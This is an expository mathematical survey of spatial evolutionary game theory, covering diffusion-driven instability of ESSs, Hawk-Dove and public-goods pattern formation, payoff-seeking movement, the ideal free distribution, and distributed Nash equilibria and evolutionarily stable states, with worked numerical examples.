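The ESS condition makes q·Aq negative unless q is zero. The last term is negative in every mode that varies over space. Unequal diffusion rates only change the weights in the sum and can't make any term positive. The disturbance's amplitude therefore shrinks at least as fast as diffusion alone would flatten the slowest-diffusing strategy.

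A disturbance does not shrink if it adds a uniform surplus of individuals with the mix p̂, because q and λ_k are then both zero. The population remains at the new density, so the theorem compares populations with the same total.

If a strategy absent from the ESS has a payoff below the mean at p̂, a few newcomers using it decline at a rate equal to the shortfall plus λ_k d_j. Faster movement therefore only makes a spatially uneven group of them disappear faster. In Kronik and Cohen's more general model, the fate of rare invaders likewise depends only on their own growth rate, not on how the residents respond. An absent strategy whose payoff equals the residents' at p̂ is harder to treat, because the linear calculation gives a rate of zero for a uniform invasion. Vickers's theorem, as Novozhilov and colleagues state it, also covers this case.

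The proof depends on local regulation, and an ESS can lose stability in models without it. The linear argument applies only to small disturbances, whereas the argument for equal diffusion rates covers disturbances of any size.

### Stable states that fail the ESS condition

Diffusion flattens the profile of each strategy, but it can still destabilise a state if it flattens some profiles much faster than others. A local surplus of one strategy may disappear only because other strategies respond to it, and fast diffusion weakens their response by spreading it over the whole region. Alan Turing discovered this kind of diffusion-driven instability in a model of chemical reactions.

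Suppose that strategy i barely moves and all the others diffuse very fast. The others then stay almost uniform, so the only disturbance left is a surplus c_i of strategy i. Its deviation q is c_i times the difference between pure strategy i and p̂. Putting this into the linear equation gives

dc_i/dt ≈ p̂_i (a_ii − b_i) c_i, where b_i = Σ_j p̂_j a_ji.

Here b_i is the payoff to the mix p̂ against strategy i. The surplus grows if strategy i's payoff against itself exceeds b_i. This cannot happen for an interior ESS, because pure strategy i is one of the mixes the ESS inequality covers.

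In Zeeman's game, strategy 1 earns 0 against itself, while the equal mix earns (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3 against it. The equal mix is therefore not an ESS, although it is stable in a well-mixed population. The linearised equation shows how the other strategies normally limit the growth of strategy 1. Each entry below gives the effect, per extra individual, of a small surplus of one strategy on the growth of another.

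| | surplus of 1 | surplus of 2 | surplus of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| growth of 1 | +4/9 | +1 | −13/9 |
| growth of 2 | −5/9 | −1 | +14/9 |
| growth of 3 | +1/9 | 0 | −1/9 |

A surplus of strategy 1 promotes its own growth at the rate 4/9. But it also reduces strategy 2, which strategy 1 exploits, and increases strategy 3, which does well against strategy 1. In a well-mixed population, these two changes are strong enough to bring strategy 1 back down. If strategies 2 and 3 diffuse quickly, the changes spread away from the surplus.

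To find the point at which stability is lost, subtract λ_k d_i from the i-th diagonal entry of the table. Suppose that λ_1 d_1 = 0.1 and that strategies 2 and 3 share the same rate, with s = λ_1 d_2 = λ_1 d_3. The determinant of the resulting matrix for the first mode is

(31s² − 30s − 1)/90 = (31s + 1)(s − 1)/90.

If the determinant is positive, one of the three growth rates is positive, so the first mode grows once s exceeds 1. Below that value, all disturbances in this mode decay by the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the standard stability test for cubic equations. On an interval of length 1, the threshold is at d_1 ≈ 0.010 and d_2 = d_3 ≈ 0.101. At s = 2, where the two fast rates are twice their threshold values, the disturbance grows at a rate of about 0.12 and doubles roughly every six units of time.

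The other modes on the interval are still stable at the threshold. The second grows only if s exceeds about 3.8, and the third and all finer modes never grow, because strategy 1 diffuses too fast at those scales.

At the threshold, for every 10 extra users of strategy 1 at a place, there are 2 fewer users of strategy 2 and 1 more of strategy 3, so places with more users of strategy 1 also have more individuals in total. The three changes sum to zero when each is multiplied by its strategy's diffusion rate, as local regulation requires in any stationary state.

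Stability also depends on the length of the interval. If the interval is short enough that λ_1 d_1 exceeds 4/9, strategy 1 spreads out faster than it can promote its own growth, and the equal mix is stable no matter how fast the other strategies diffuse. Instability also requires a large gap between the diffusion rates. If strategies 2 and 3 diffuse at the same rate, and that rate is no more than about 9.06 times that of strategy 1, no instability can occur, whatever the interval's length.

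Lengthening the interval can make the uniform state stable again. With d_1 = 0.01 and d_2 = d_3 = 0.1, a mode grows only if λ_k d_1 lies between 0.1 and 0.233, so a disturbance that is too broad or too fine doesn't grow. The first mode grows when the interval is between 0.65 and 0.99 units long, and the second when it is between 1.30 and 1.99. At a length of 1.1, neither grows, so the uniform state is stable. Beyond 1.30 at least one mode always grows, because the ranges for successive modes overlap. Since stability depends on a habitat's size and shape, Kronik and Cohen conclude that breaking up the habitat may change which strategies persist there even if nothing else changes.

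### What replaces the uniform state

The linear calculation shows that a disturbance grows, but not where the population ends up. The disturbance need not become a pattern. In Zeeman's game, the population could instead move to a uniform state in which every individual uses strategy 1. That state is also an ESS, so by Vickers's theorem it is stable at all diffusion rates.

Vickers, Hutson and C. J. Budd addressed this question in 1993 using bifurcation theory, which studies how stationary states appear, disappear or change stability as a parameter varies. They proved that, under suitable conditions, the instability leads to patterned states, in which the mix differs permanently from place to place. Local regulation keeps an ESS from losing stability, but their result shows that it does not rule out patterns in general, because a game may have other stable mixes.

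They also followed the patterned states numerically, tracking a solution as the parameters changed. The branches of solutions formed loops, and further branches with less symmetrical patterns connected these loops. Zeeman's game illustrates how a loop might form. As the interval lengthens at fixed diffusion rates, the first mode starts to grow at one length and stops growing at another, so a branch of patterns that leaves the uniform state at the first length could rejoin it at the second.

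### Which stable mixes are vulnerable

A stable mix can fail the ESS condition and still be stable at every diffusion rate. For an interior mix of three strategies that attracts nearby mixes exponentially, only strategies with a_ii greater than b_i contribute positive terms to the determinant. If there is no such strategy, every disturbance that varies over space decays at all diffusion rates. If there is one, the mix becomes unstable when that strategy diffuses slowly enough and the others diffuse fast enough.

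The following game has a stable equal mix that is not an ESS but is still safe:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| payoff to 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| payoff to 3 | 15 | −5 | 0 |

Each strategy earns 10/3 at the equal mix. The mix earns 8, 1 and 1 against the three pure strategies, which all earn 0 against themselves, so it passes the three tests that matter for diffusion. It fails the full ESS condition, which requires q·Aq to be negative for every deviation q. The deviation q = (0, 1, −1), which replaces users of strategy 3 with users of strategy 2, gives q·Aq = 4. Vickers's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for stability at every diffusion rate.

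In two-strategy games the distinction between stable mixes and ESSs disappears. Any deviation has the form q = (h, −h), for which

q·Aq = (a_11 − a_12 − a_21 + a_22) h².

The same bracket, multiplied by p̂_1 p̂_2, is the growth rate of a small deviation in the replicator equation. If it is negative, the interior mix is an ESS and Vickers's theorem applies. If it is positive, the mix is unstable even without movement, as in games with two stable pure strategies. In a two-strategy game, every interior mix that is asymptotically stable when well mixed is therefore an ESS, so unequal diffusion cannot destabilise it under local regulation.

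The table of effects leads to the same conclusion. Hadeler's lecture explains that a diffusion-driven instability with two interacting types requires one type to promote its own growth while the other restrains the system. In the two-strategy example, a surplus of either strategy lowers that strategy's own growth, by 4/45 per individual for strategy 1 and 2/45 for strategy 2. Because both strategies limit their own growth, slowing the diffusion of one cannot allow its surplus to grow.

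## What changes when payoffs affect crowding or steer movement?

A place with a high mean payoff gains extra individuals under density-dependent regulation, but not under local regulation. Novozhilov and colleagues state a theorem that, as a result, a uniform population at an ESS is unstable for some payoff matrices and diffusion rates.

### The link between density and mix

Under density-dependent regulation, strategy i grows at the rate (Ap)_i + F(N), where F falls as the local total N rises. Let m be the payoff that every strategy earns at an interior ESS p̂, and let N̂ be the density at which crowding cancels it, so that F(N̂) = −m. Now disturb the uniform state in a single spatial mode:

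n_i = N̂ [p̂_i + c_i(t) ψ_k(x)].

The sum s = Σ c_i is the relative surplus of individuals, and the disturbance in the shares is q = c − s p̂, as before. For small disturbances,

dc_i/dt = p̂_i [(Aq)_i − γs] − λ_k d_i c_i, with γ = |F′(N̂)| N̂.

The number γ measures the crowding effect. If density is 1% above N̂, every strategy grows more slowly by γ/100. The measure of size from the earlier proof now changes at the rate

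d/dt ½ Σ c_i²/p̂_i = q·Aq + s (p̂·Aq) − γs² − λ_k Σ d_i c_i²/p̂_i.

The second term is new, and it is the only one that can be positive at an ESS. The factor p̂·Aq is the change in mean payoff due to the change in the mix, so the term is positive when more crowded places have mixes with higher mean payoffs. Local regulation subtracts the local mean payoff from everyone's growth, which removes this term.

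A positive term in this sum does not necessarily make the disturbance grow. If all strategies diffuse at the same rate, movement again only speeds up the decay of small disturbances, and the ESS stays stable. If the payoff matrix is symmetric, the ESS stays stable whatever the diffusion rates, because p̂·Aq then equals q·Ap̂, which is zero at an interior equilibrium. The ESS in Fisher's model of population genetics therefore stays stable under both kinds of regulation.

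For other games, suppose again that strategy i barely moves and the others diffuse very fast. Only the surplus c_i remains, and

dc_i/dt ≈ p̂_i (a_ii − m − γ) c_i.

The surplus grows if a_ii > m + |F′(N̂)| N̂, that is, if users of strategy i earn more from each other than everyone earns at equilibrium, by more than the crowding effect. Under local regulation, a_ii had to exceed the payoff of the mix p̂ against strategy i. No interior ESS allows that, but an ESS can have a_ii greater than m.

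According to Novozhilov and colleagues, Cressman and Vickers found exact conditions for patterns in games with two and three strategies. With two strategies, the effect of strategy i's surplus on its own growth is p̂_i (a_ii − m − γ) at any diffusion rates. The test just derived is exact in this case, in that the uniform state can become unstable if and only if this effect is positive for one of the strategies. It then loses stability when that strategy diffuses slowly enough and the other diffuses fast enough.

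### Slow Doves and fast Hawks

In a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 3, a Hawk earns −1/2 against a Hawk and 2 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk and 1 against a Dove. The ESS is two thirds Hawks, where both strategies earn 1/3 on average. If crowding adds F(N) = −κN to per-capita growth, the population settles at N̂ = 1/(3κ), so the crowding effect γ = κN̂ is also 1/3.

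Doves pass the test for instability, because the 1 that they earn from each other exceeds 1/3 + 1/3. Hawks fail it. The linear equation gives the effect, per extra individual, of a surplus of either strategy:

| | surplus of Hawks | surplus of Doves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| growth of Hawks | −7/9 | +8/9 |
| growth of Doves | −2/9 | +1/9 |

To include movement in the first spatial mode, subtract h = λ_1 d_H from the Hawks' diagonal entry and δ = λ_1 d_D from the Doves'. The determinant becomes

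(1/9) [1 + 7δ − h(1 − 9δ)].

The sum of the diagonal entries is always negative, so the mode grows exactly when the determinant is negative. That requires δ < 1/9 and

h > (1 + 7δ)/(1 − 9δ).

With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 1.35/0.55 ≈ 2.45. On an interval of length 1, this corresponds to diffusion rates of about 0.005 for Doves and 0.25 for Hawks, a ratio of about 49.1. The minimum of h/δ over all values of δ is 49, at δ = 1/21, so Hawks have to diffuse at least 49 times as fast as Doves, whatever the size of the region.

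The table shows why clusters form. A few extra Doves at a place make peaceful encounters more common there, which raises the Doves' payoffs by more than the extra crowding lowers them, so the Doves multiply. Hawks gain even more from the extra Doves, and in a well-mixed population they multiply until the surplus of Doves is gone. When Hawks move fast, however, most of the extra Hawks leave and spread over the whole region, so the cluster of Doves loses little to them and keeps growing. At the threshold, there are only 11 extra Hawks for every 40 extra Doves at a place.

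Whether a pattern forms depends on details that do not affect the ESS. With F(N) = −κN, Doves pass the test only if Hawks are the majority at the ESS, so a prize of 0.4 and an injury cost of 1.2 cannot produce a pattern. In the present game, adding the same background growth rate b to all four payoffs leaves the ESS unchanged but makes the population denser and raises the crowding effect to 1/3 + b. Once b reaches 1/3, Doves fail the test and the uniform state is stable at all diffusion rates.

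With three strategies, two slow ones can grow together even if neither passes the test alone. For example, suppose the Doves consist of two equally common types that each earn 0.6 against their own type and 1.4 against the other, and that Hawks treat both alike. The mix is still an ESS at which everyone earns 1/3, and each type's payoff against itself is below the 2/3 that the test requires. But if both types of Dove are slow, an equal surplus of the two grows just as the surplus of Doves did.

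### What the clusters do to average payoffs

Yao, Xu and Cooney (2025), in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games*, simulated this game to find out what the clusters grow into. They doubled all the payoffs, which leaves the ESS and the minimum ratio of 49 unchanged. They used both the differential equations and a model of individuals that reproduce, die and hop at random along a row of 100 patches, each holding about 444 Hawks and 222 Doves at equilibrium.

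In the differential equations, with the Doves' diffusion rate set at 0.1 on an interval of length 40, the threshold for the Hawks' diffusion rate was 4.917. Just above it, at 4.93, the population settled into a smooth pattern with six peaks, as the linear calculation predicts. At higher rates there were fewer peaks, and most Doves lived in them, while Hawks remained fairly common everywhere. The model of individuals also produced waves once Hawks moved about 50 times as often as Doves, which agrees well with the equations given that births and deaths in this model are random.

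In both models, faster Hawks increased the average numbers and payoffs of both strategies once patterns had formed. The higher payoffs do not mean faster growth, because individuals in the clusters also face more crowding. In a stationary state, each strategy's births and deaths balance over the region, so its average payoff equals κ times the average density around its users.

### Public goods on continuous ground and on networks

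The best-known patterns of this type come from a game in *Spatial Dynamics of Ecological Public Goods* (Wakano, Nowak and Hauert, 2009), in which cooperators contribute to a common pool and defectors only take from it. Each cooperator contributes 1 unit, and the total is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. A cooperator in a group of S therefore gets back r/S from its own contribution, which is more than it put in only if S is smaller than r.

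Groups are small where the population is sparse, so cooperators do well there and the population grows. Larger groups then favour defectors. Density affects which strategy does better, as well as slowing everyone's growth. The two strategies can coexist in a well-mixed population. Near this equilibrium, cooperators promote their own growth and defectors restrain it, like the Doves and Hawks above, so diffusion can destabilise the uniform state. The resulting patterns can be static, almost static with sudden bursts of change, or chaotic in space and time.

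Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks*, put this game on a network of 1,000 sites, with individuals moving along the links. The modes of the network replace the spatial modes of an interval, and the calculation is otherwise the same. Write J_11 for the effect of a surplus of cooperators on their own growth, J_12 for the effect of defectors on cooperators, and so on. The critical ratio of the defectors' mobility to the cooperators' is

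[J_11 J_22 − 2 J_12 J_21 + 2 √(J_12 J_21 (J_12 J_21 − J_11 J_22))] / J_11².

The formula gives 49 again when Doves are type 1 and Hawks are type 2. Roy and colleagues obtained about 17.55 for the public goods game with groups of up to 30 and r = 4.

At a ratio of 100, the average density of cooperators rose from 0.020 to 0.102 and that of defectors from 0.102 to 0.167. Cooperators outnumbered defectors at about 35% of the sites, although defectors had been about five times as common everywhere before. Cooperators were the majority more than twice as often in the fifth of sites with the most links as in the fifth with the fewest, but the correlation between a site's number of links and a majority of cooperators was only about 0.17. In a simplified model where each site exchanges migrants with an average of the whole network, a site with an intermediate number of links has two stable states,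 and its history determines which one it reaches. This may explain why the correlation was weak.

The whole network also depends on its history. When Roy and colleagues lowered the mobility ratio after a pattern had formed, the pattern persisted well below the linear threshold of 17.55, including at 11 and 8.6. The threshold therefore marks where the uniform state loses stability, but patterns can exist at lower ratios.

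### Movement towards higher payoffs

Diffusion assumes that individuals ignore their surroundings when they move. deForest and Belmonte (2012), in *Spatial Pattern Dynamics due to the Fitness Gradient Flux in Evolutionary Games*, let them also drift towards places where their own strategy earns more. The net flow of strategy i past a point becomes

−d_i ∇n_i + β n_i ∇(Ap)_i,

where β measures how strongly individuals respond to differences in payoff. The growth terms are those of local regulation, so any new effect comes from the movement.

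Payoff-seeking can work against diffusion. In a coordination game, where each strategy does best against itself, individuals gain by moving towards others of their own kind. The attraction is strongest where the two strategies are equally common, and there it outweighs the spreading effect of diffusion once β exceeds

β_c = 4 d_1 d_2 / [d_2 (a_11 − a_12) + d_1 (a_22 − a_21)].

Above this value, the equation behaves like a heat equation run backwards. The finest ripples grow fastest, without limit, so the equation no longer gives usable predictions. deForest and Belmonte simulated a game with a payoff of 1 when both players choose strategy 1 and 2 when both choose strategy 2. The diffusion rates were 1 and 3, which gives β_c = 2.4. With diffusion alone, strategy 2 gradually displaced strategy 1. Payoff-seeking slowed the advance and stopped it completely once β reached 0.7, well within the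 range where the equation works.

They also removed births, deaths and diffusion, so that individuals could only move towards higher payoffs. The result depends on the sign of a_12 + a_21 − a_11 − a_22. If this sum is negative, as in every coordination game, individuals with the same strategy gather in ever tighter clumps and the equation fails. If it is positive, the mix of strategies becomes the same everywhere. The sum is always positive in a two-strategy game with an interior ESS, so this movement evens out the mix in the Hawk-Dove game when individuals of both strategies move towards higher payoffs equally strongly and do not diffuse.

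Yao and colleagues allowed the two strategies to respond differently. In their model of individuals, a migrant chooses between neighbouring patches with probabilities proportional to e^(w × payoff), where w is the sensitivity of its strategy. The corresponding differential equation has a flow of −d_i ∇n_i + 2 d_i w_i n_i ∇(Ap)_i. With a prize of 4, an injury cost of 6 and equal diffusion rates, their threshold for instability is

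w_D > 1.125 + 2.5 w_H.

Doves attract each other because a Dove earns more where Doves are common, while Hawks that follow them break up the clusters. But above the threshold, infinitely many modes grow, including the finest, so the model again fails to predict a definite pattern size. The same problem appeared earlier in Helbing's *Pattern Formation, Social Forces, and Diffusion Instability in Games with Success-Driven Motion* (2009) and Funk and Hauert's *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* (2019).

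Yao and colleagues found two ways to avoid this problem. One is to let individuals respond to the average payoff over a short stretch around them, so they don't react to arbitrarily fine ripples. The other is to combine payoff-seeking Doves with fast Hawks. With diffusion rates of 4.2 for Hawks and 0.1 for Doves, the Hawks are slightly too slow to cause an instability by themselves, but if w_H = 0.05, patterns of a definite size appear once w_D exceeds 0.848.

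Stronger payoff-seeking by Doves raised the average payoff of both strategies in the differential equations with fast Hawks, but lowered both in the model of individuals with similar settings. In both models, Doves became more numerous, Hawks became fewer, and Doves earned more on average than Hawks.

When Hawks and Doves moved equally often in the individual-based model, with w_H = 0.1, average payoffs and population sizes fell sharply once w_D passed about 6 and recovered only slightly at higher values. So individuals who all move towards higher payoffs can end up with lower ones. It is hard to say how general this is, because the differential equations give no comparable prediction for equal mobility and give the opposite result when Hawks are fast.

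### Movement towards better surroundings

Individuals may find it easier to judge the state of a place than the payoff they would get there. *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion* (Yao and Cooney, 2025) models people who harvest a renewable resource with either low or high effort. High-effort harvesters deplete the environment faster. Payoffs depend on environmental quality, and both types move towards places where it is higher.

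Patterns form when low-effort harvesters respond more strongly to environmental quality than high-effort ones do. Low-effort harvesters improve the environment where they gather, which attracts more of them. Environmental quality and payoffs in these places are higher than in the uniform state. Yet across the whole region, the number of harvesters, their average payoff and average environmental quality can all be lower than they would be without movement. Yao and Cooney call this a spatial social dilemma.

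Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, found a similar contrast in a model where cooperators produce the public good, a substance that diffuses. For a wide range of settings, patterns caused by fast-diffusing defectors appeared to increase both cooperation and the amount of the good across the region. Patterns caused by cooperators moving towards the good tended to reduce both. In these models, clusters of cooperators are poor evidence that the population as a whole is doing better, because the effect depends on which kind of movement produced them.

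### Does payoff-seeking equalise payoffs?

Ecologists often assume that animals free to choose where to live will reach an ideal free distribution, in which all occupied patches give the same payoff and no empty patch would give more. Fretwell and Lucas introduced this idea in 1970, and Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008) review it in *The ideal free distribution*. In the model, the animals are equally good competitors, know the quality of every patch and can move at no cost, and the payoff in a patch falls as more of them settle there.

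Suppose 20 animals divide between two patches, with n_1 in the first and n_2 in the second, and the payoffs are 1 − n_1/20 and 2(1 − n_2/10). The ideal free distribution puts 12 animals in the first patch and 8 in the second, where every animal gets 0.4. If some animals switch patches, the patch they join becomes worse than the one they left, so they would do better by moving back. Choosing a patch is a game, and the ideal free distribution is its only Nash equilibrium. Cressman and Křivan proved in 2006 that it is also an ESS, which requires payoffs to fall with density.

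Payoffs in the games above depend on the mix of strategies and may not fall as density rises. If Hawks and Doves move towards higher payoffs without selection, the mix becomes uniform and each strategy earns the same everywhere. But the total density can be arranged in any way, and Hawks may still earn more or less than Doves. Payoff-driven movement without selection therefore has many possible steady states with the same constant payoffs, a contrast with the ideal free distribution that *A game-theoretic mechanism for aggregation and dispersal of interacting populations* (2018) also makes. In coordination games, joining one's own kind raises its payoff, so small differences between places grow.

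Random movement also prevents payoffs from becoming exactly equal. Under the rule Yao and colleagues use, without births and deaths, the flow of a strategy stops when its density is proportional to e^(2w × payoff). If one place has twice as many users of that strategy as another, its users must then earn ln 2/(2w) more. For w = 1 that is about 0.35, roughly half of what everyone earns at the ESS of Yao and colleagues' game. The difference approaches zero only as w becomes very large.

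When births and deaths are included, the relevant quantity is net growth, meaning payoff minus losses from crowding. *Ideal Free Dispersal under General Spatial heterogeneity and Time Periodicity* (2020) explains that in a constant environment, an ideal free population has zero net growth at every place. A uniform population at an ESS meets this condition, but the clusters of Doves that can form when Hawks move fast do not. At the centre of a cluster, both strategies have positive net growth, and the surplus keeps moving to places where net growth is negative. An individual in one of those places would do better by moving to the centre and staying there. Distributed Nash equilibrium, a spatial version of the Nash condition, also implies equal payoffs everywhere, so patterns that persist only because of diffusion are an obvious test of that concept.

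Payoff-seeking behaves so differently here partly because individuals in the model of Yao and colleagues respond to payoffs from the game and ignore crowding. If Doves responded to net growth instead, while Hawks moved at random and both diffused at the same rate, the instability threshold would be w_D = 2.25, according to the linear calculation for a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 6. This is twice the threshold of 1.125 for Doves that respond to payoffs alone. Crowding makes a cluster less attractive but does not cancel the advantage of being among Doves.

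Křivan and colleagues emphasise that even a perfect ideal free distribution does not maximise the average payoff. If 14 of the 20 animals lived in the first patch and 6 in the second, their average payoff would be 0.45 instead of 0.4. But those in the first patch would get 0.3 and those in the second 0.8, so animals in the first patch would gain by moving, which would lower the average.

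## What are a distributed Nash equilibrium and a distributed evolutionarily stable state?

Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability are defined for a single mix of strategies, but in a patterned population the mix differs from place to place. Bratus' and colleagues therefore restated both conditions for the distribution of strategies across the whole space. They assumed global regulation, under which positive payoffs make crowded places grow faster. As a result, a uniform population at an ESS can break up into patterns even when all strategies diffuse at the same rate.

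### The integral simplex

Mathematicians call the set of all possible mixes in a well-mixed population a simplex. Under global regulation, the state of the population is instead a list of profiles u(x) = (u_1(x), …, u_k(x)), which give each strategy's density relative to the regional average and satisfy

Σ_i ∫ u_i(x) dx = 1.

Bratus, Posvyanskii and Novozhilov (2014), in *Replicator Equations and Space*, call the set of all such profiles the integral simplex. Only the total over all strategies and places is fixed. Take, for example, these profiles on the unit interval:

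u_1 = 1/3 + (1/3) cos(πx), u_2 = 2/3 − (1/3) cos(πx).

The density is 1 everywhere, but strategy 1 makes up two thirds of the population at the left end and is absent at the right end. Strategy 1's total over the interval is ū_1 = 1/3, and strategy 2's is ū_2 = 2/3. The totals of any profile form an ordinary mix ū, and many profiles have the same totals.

*Solutions with a bounded support promote permanence of a distributed replicator equation* (Bratus, Posvyanskii and Novozhilov, 2016) defines a profile as being on the boundary of the integral simplex if some strategy's total is zero. Densities are continuous and never negative, so a strategy whose total is zero is absent everywhere. The note that introduced the distributed definitions uses a stricter notion of the interior, in which every strategy is present everywhere. The example above is interior in the first sense but not in the second.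 Two profiles count as close only if both their heights and their slopes are close, so a profile with small but very steep ripples is not close to a flat one.

### The two definitions

A profile ŵ(x) is a distributed Nash equilibrium if

∫ u·Aŵ dx ≤ ∫ ŵ·Aŵ dx for every profile u in the integral simplex.

A small group of newcomers may use any strategies and settle anywhere. Each newcomer earns what its strategy earns against the residents at its location. The left-hand side is the newcomers' mean payoff, and the right-hand side is the residents'. At a distributed Nash equilibrium, no such group has a higher mean payoff than the residents.

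If ŵ is uniform, the payoffs Aŵ are the same at every place and can be taken outside the integral, so

∫ u·Aŵ dx = ū·Aŵ.

Where the newcomers settle no longer matters, and their totals ū can be any ordinary mix, so the condition becomes p·Aŵ ≤ ŵ·Aŵ for every mix p. A uniform state is therefore a distributed Nash equilibrium exactly when its mix is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In the running two-strategy example, the uniform state (1/3, 2/3) is a distributed Nash equilibrium because every newcomer earns 1 everywhere.

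The second definition does the same for the ESS inequality. A profile ŵ(x) is a distributed evolutionarily stable state, or DESS, if

∫ ŵ·Au dx > ∫ u·Au dx for every profile u ≠ ŵ close to ŵ.

Now the population has the profile u, and a small group with the original profile ŵ enters it. The group must earn more than the population on average over the region. It may earn less in some places if it makes up for this elsewhere.

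For example, let ŵ be the uniform state (1/3, 2/3), and let u be ŵ with a wave h cos(πx) added to strategy 1 and subtracted from strategy 2. In population u, a group with profile ŵ has an average payoff of 1, while the population itself averages 1 − 0.3h². The population does worse because users of each strategy are concentrated where they meet more of their own kind. The inequality holds for this family of profiles, but the definition also requires it for nearby profiles in which the total density varies.

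### When the uniform state stays stable

Suppose an interior mix ŵ is asymptotically stable in a well-mixed population, and every strategy earns β there. Bratus' and colleagues state that the uniform state ŵ can be asymptotically stable in the region only if

Σ d_i > β/λ_1.

To obtain this condition, they disturb the uniform state in one spatial mode, with amplitude c_i for strategy i. A wave adds as much at some places as it removes at others, so for small disturbances the regional mean payoff does not change, and

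dc_i/dt = ŵ_i (Ac)_i − λ_k d_i c_i.

The growth rates of the k-th mode add up to Σ ŵ_i a_ii − λ_k Σ d_i. Stability in the well-mixed population requires Σ ŵ_i a_ii < β, so the growth rates always add up to less than β − λ_1 Σ d_i, and their sum is negative if the condition holds. Stability requires a negative sum, but this bound alone does not show that the condition is necessary.

The role of β is clearest when all strategies diffuse at the same rate d. A wave can then make some places denser and others sparser while leaving the mix at ŵ everywhere. A place with 1% more individuals than average has payoffs 1% higher, so the wave grows at the rate β − λ_k d. The wave dies out only if diffusion flattens it faster than the higher payoffs build it up.

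In the running example β is 1, so on the unit interval the threshold for the sum of the rates is 1/π² ≈ 0.101. With d_1 = 0.03 and d_2 = 0.02, the sum is 0.05, which is below the threshold. The linear equation gives a growth rate of about 0.77 for the first mode and 0.10 for the second, while finer modes decay. If the rates stay in the ratio 3 to 2, the uniform state becomes stable when they reach about 0.134 and 0.089. Their sum is then more than twice the threshold, so exceeding the threshold does not guarantee stability.

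Some games have an exact condition for stability. *Existence and stability of stationary solutions to spatially extended autocatalytic and hypercyclic* (Bratus, Posvyanskii and Novozhilov, 2009) studies the hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each type helps the next replicate. For three types that help equally strongly, with payoff 1, the uniform state on the unit interval is stable if the geometric mean of the three diffusion rates exceeds 1/(3π²) ≈ 0.034, and unstable if it is smaller. Because the rates are multiplied together, a low enough diffusion rate for one type destabilises the uniform state, however fast the other two diffuse.

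### Stable states as distributed Nash equilibria

In a well-mixed population, every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Bratus' and colleagues state that, similarly, in a spatially distributed population, every Lyapunov stable stationary state with all strategies present everywhere is a distributed Nash equilibrium, whether the state is uniform or patterned.

They argue by contradiction. If a stable state ŵ were not a distributed Nash equilibrium, they infer, some strategy i would earn more, averaged over all places, than the population's mean payoff. By continuity, its advantage would be at least some fixed amount ξ in every state close to ŵ. This inference has a gap when payoffs differ between places, but the rest of the argument is simple. Divide the equation for u_i by u_i and integrate over the region. As in the equal-rate model, movement can only raise the average of ln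 u_i, so

d/dt ∫ ln u_i dx > ξ.

The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The total ū_i would therefore have to grow at least as fast as a multiple of e^(ξt), which is impossible because no total can exceed 1.

### Stability in mean value

A uniform state that develops into a pattern is not stable in the usual sense, but each strategy's total may stay the same. Bratus' and colleagues use a weaker notion of stability that depends only on these totals. A stationary state ŵ(x) is stable in mean value if the totals ū_i(t) remain as close as desired to the totals of ŵ whenever they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable in mean value if they also converge to the totals of ŵ.

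The difference from ordinary stability is clear from their example of a function on the unit interval,

g(x, t) = c_0(t) + Σ c_k(t) cos(kπx).

Each cosine averages to zero, so the average of g is c_0(t). If c_0 tends to zero, so does the average of g, but the cosine terms may remain. For instance, g = e^(−t) + 0.2 cos(πx) tends to 0.2 cos(πx). If g is the disturbance to a strategy's density, the strategy's total returns to its original value but its spatial distribution does not.

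Bratus and colleagues introduced this notion in their work on self-copying molecules. In one simulation, three types each promoted only their own replication and diffused at rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Only the first type survived. Its total approached 1, as the winner's would in a well-mixed solution, but its molecules remained unevenly spread. Bratus and colleagues also state that a patterned state of the hypercycle is stable in mean value if its totals match the equilibrium of the well-mixed system.

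For games in general, the main theorem about DESSs concerns uniform states. If a uniform interior state ŵ is a DESS, Bratus' and colleagues state, it is asymptotically stable in mean value. Their proof uses the function W from the argument for equal diffusion rates, with relative densities in place of shares:

W(u) = Σ ŵ_i ∫ ln u_i dx.

Near ŵ, selection raises W at the rate ∫ ŵ·Au dx − ∫ u·Au dx, which is positive by the DESS inequality, and movement can only add to this increase. As before, W has its maximum at ŵ. The paper's conclusion is that the average of ln u_i tends to ln ŵ_i for every strategy. This does not follow merely from W being bounded and increasing. Given this limit, no strategy's total can end up below ŵ_i, and since the totals sum to 1, each must tend to ŵ_i.

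### A test for uniform states

Checking the DESS inequality directly would mean comparing ŵ with every nearby profile. Bratus' and colleagues give a sufficient condition that involves only the payoff matrix. A uniform interior equilibrium is a DESS, they state, if for some γ > 0

c·Ac ≤ −γ²|c|² for every c whose entries sum to zero.

This is equivalent to the condition q·Aq < 0 that defines an interior ESS, so by this theorem every interior ESS is also a DESS when it fills the region uniformly.

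The proof splits the deviation of u from ŵ into a change c⁰ in the totals and a wave of amplitude cˢ in each spatial mode. The population's mean payoff minus the payoff of ŵ in that population is then

c⁰·Ac⁰ + Σ cˢ·Acˢ.

The entries of c⁰ sum to zero, so the condition makes the first term negative. A wave can change the density at a place, so the entries of cˢ need not sum to zero, and the other terms can have either sign. Bratus' and colleagues assume that the totals differ from ŵ by at least a fixed amount, and choose a neighbourhood small enough that the waves cannot outweigh the first term.

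The condition is easy to check in small games. In the running example, c·Ac is −0.6c_1². In rock-scissors-paper with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and μ for a tie, it is μ|c|², so the equal mix satisfies the condition if μ is negative. For the three-member hypercycle, it is −(c_2² + c_2c_3 + c_3²), which is also negative.

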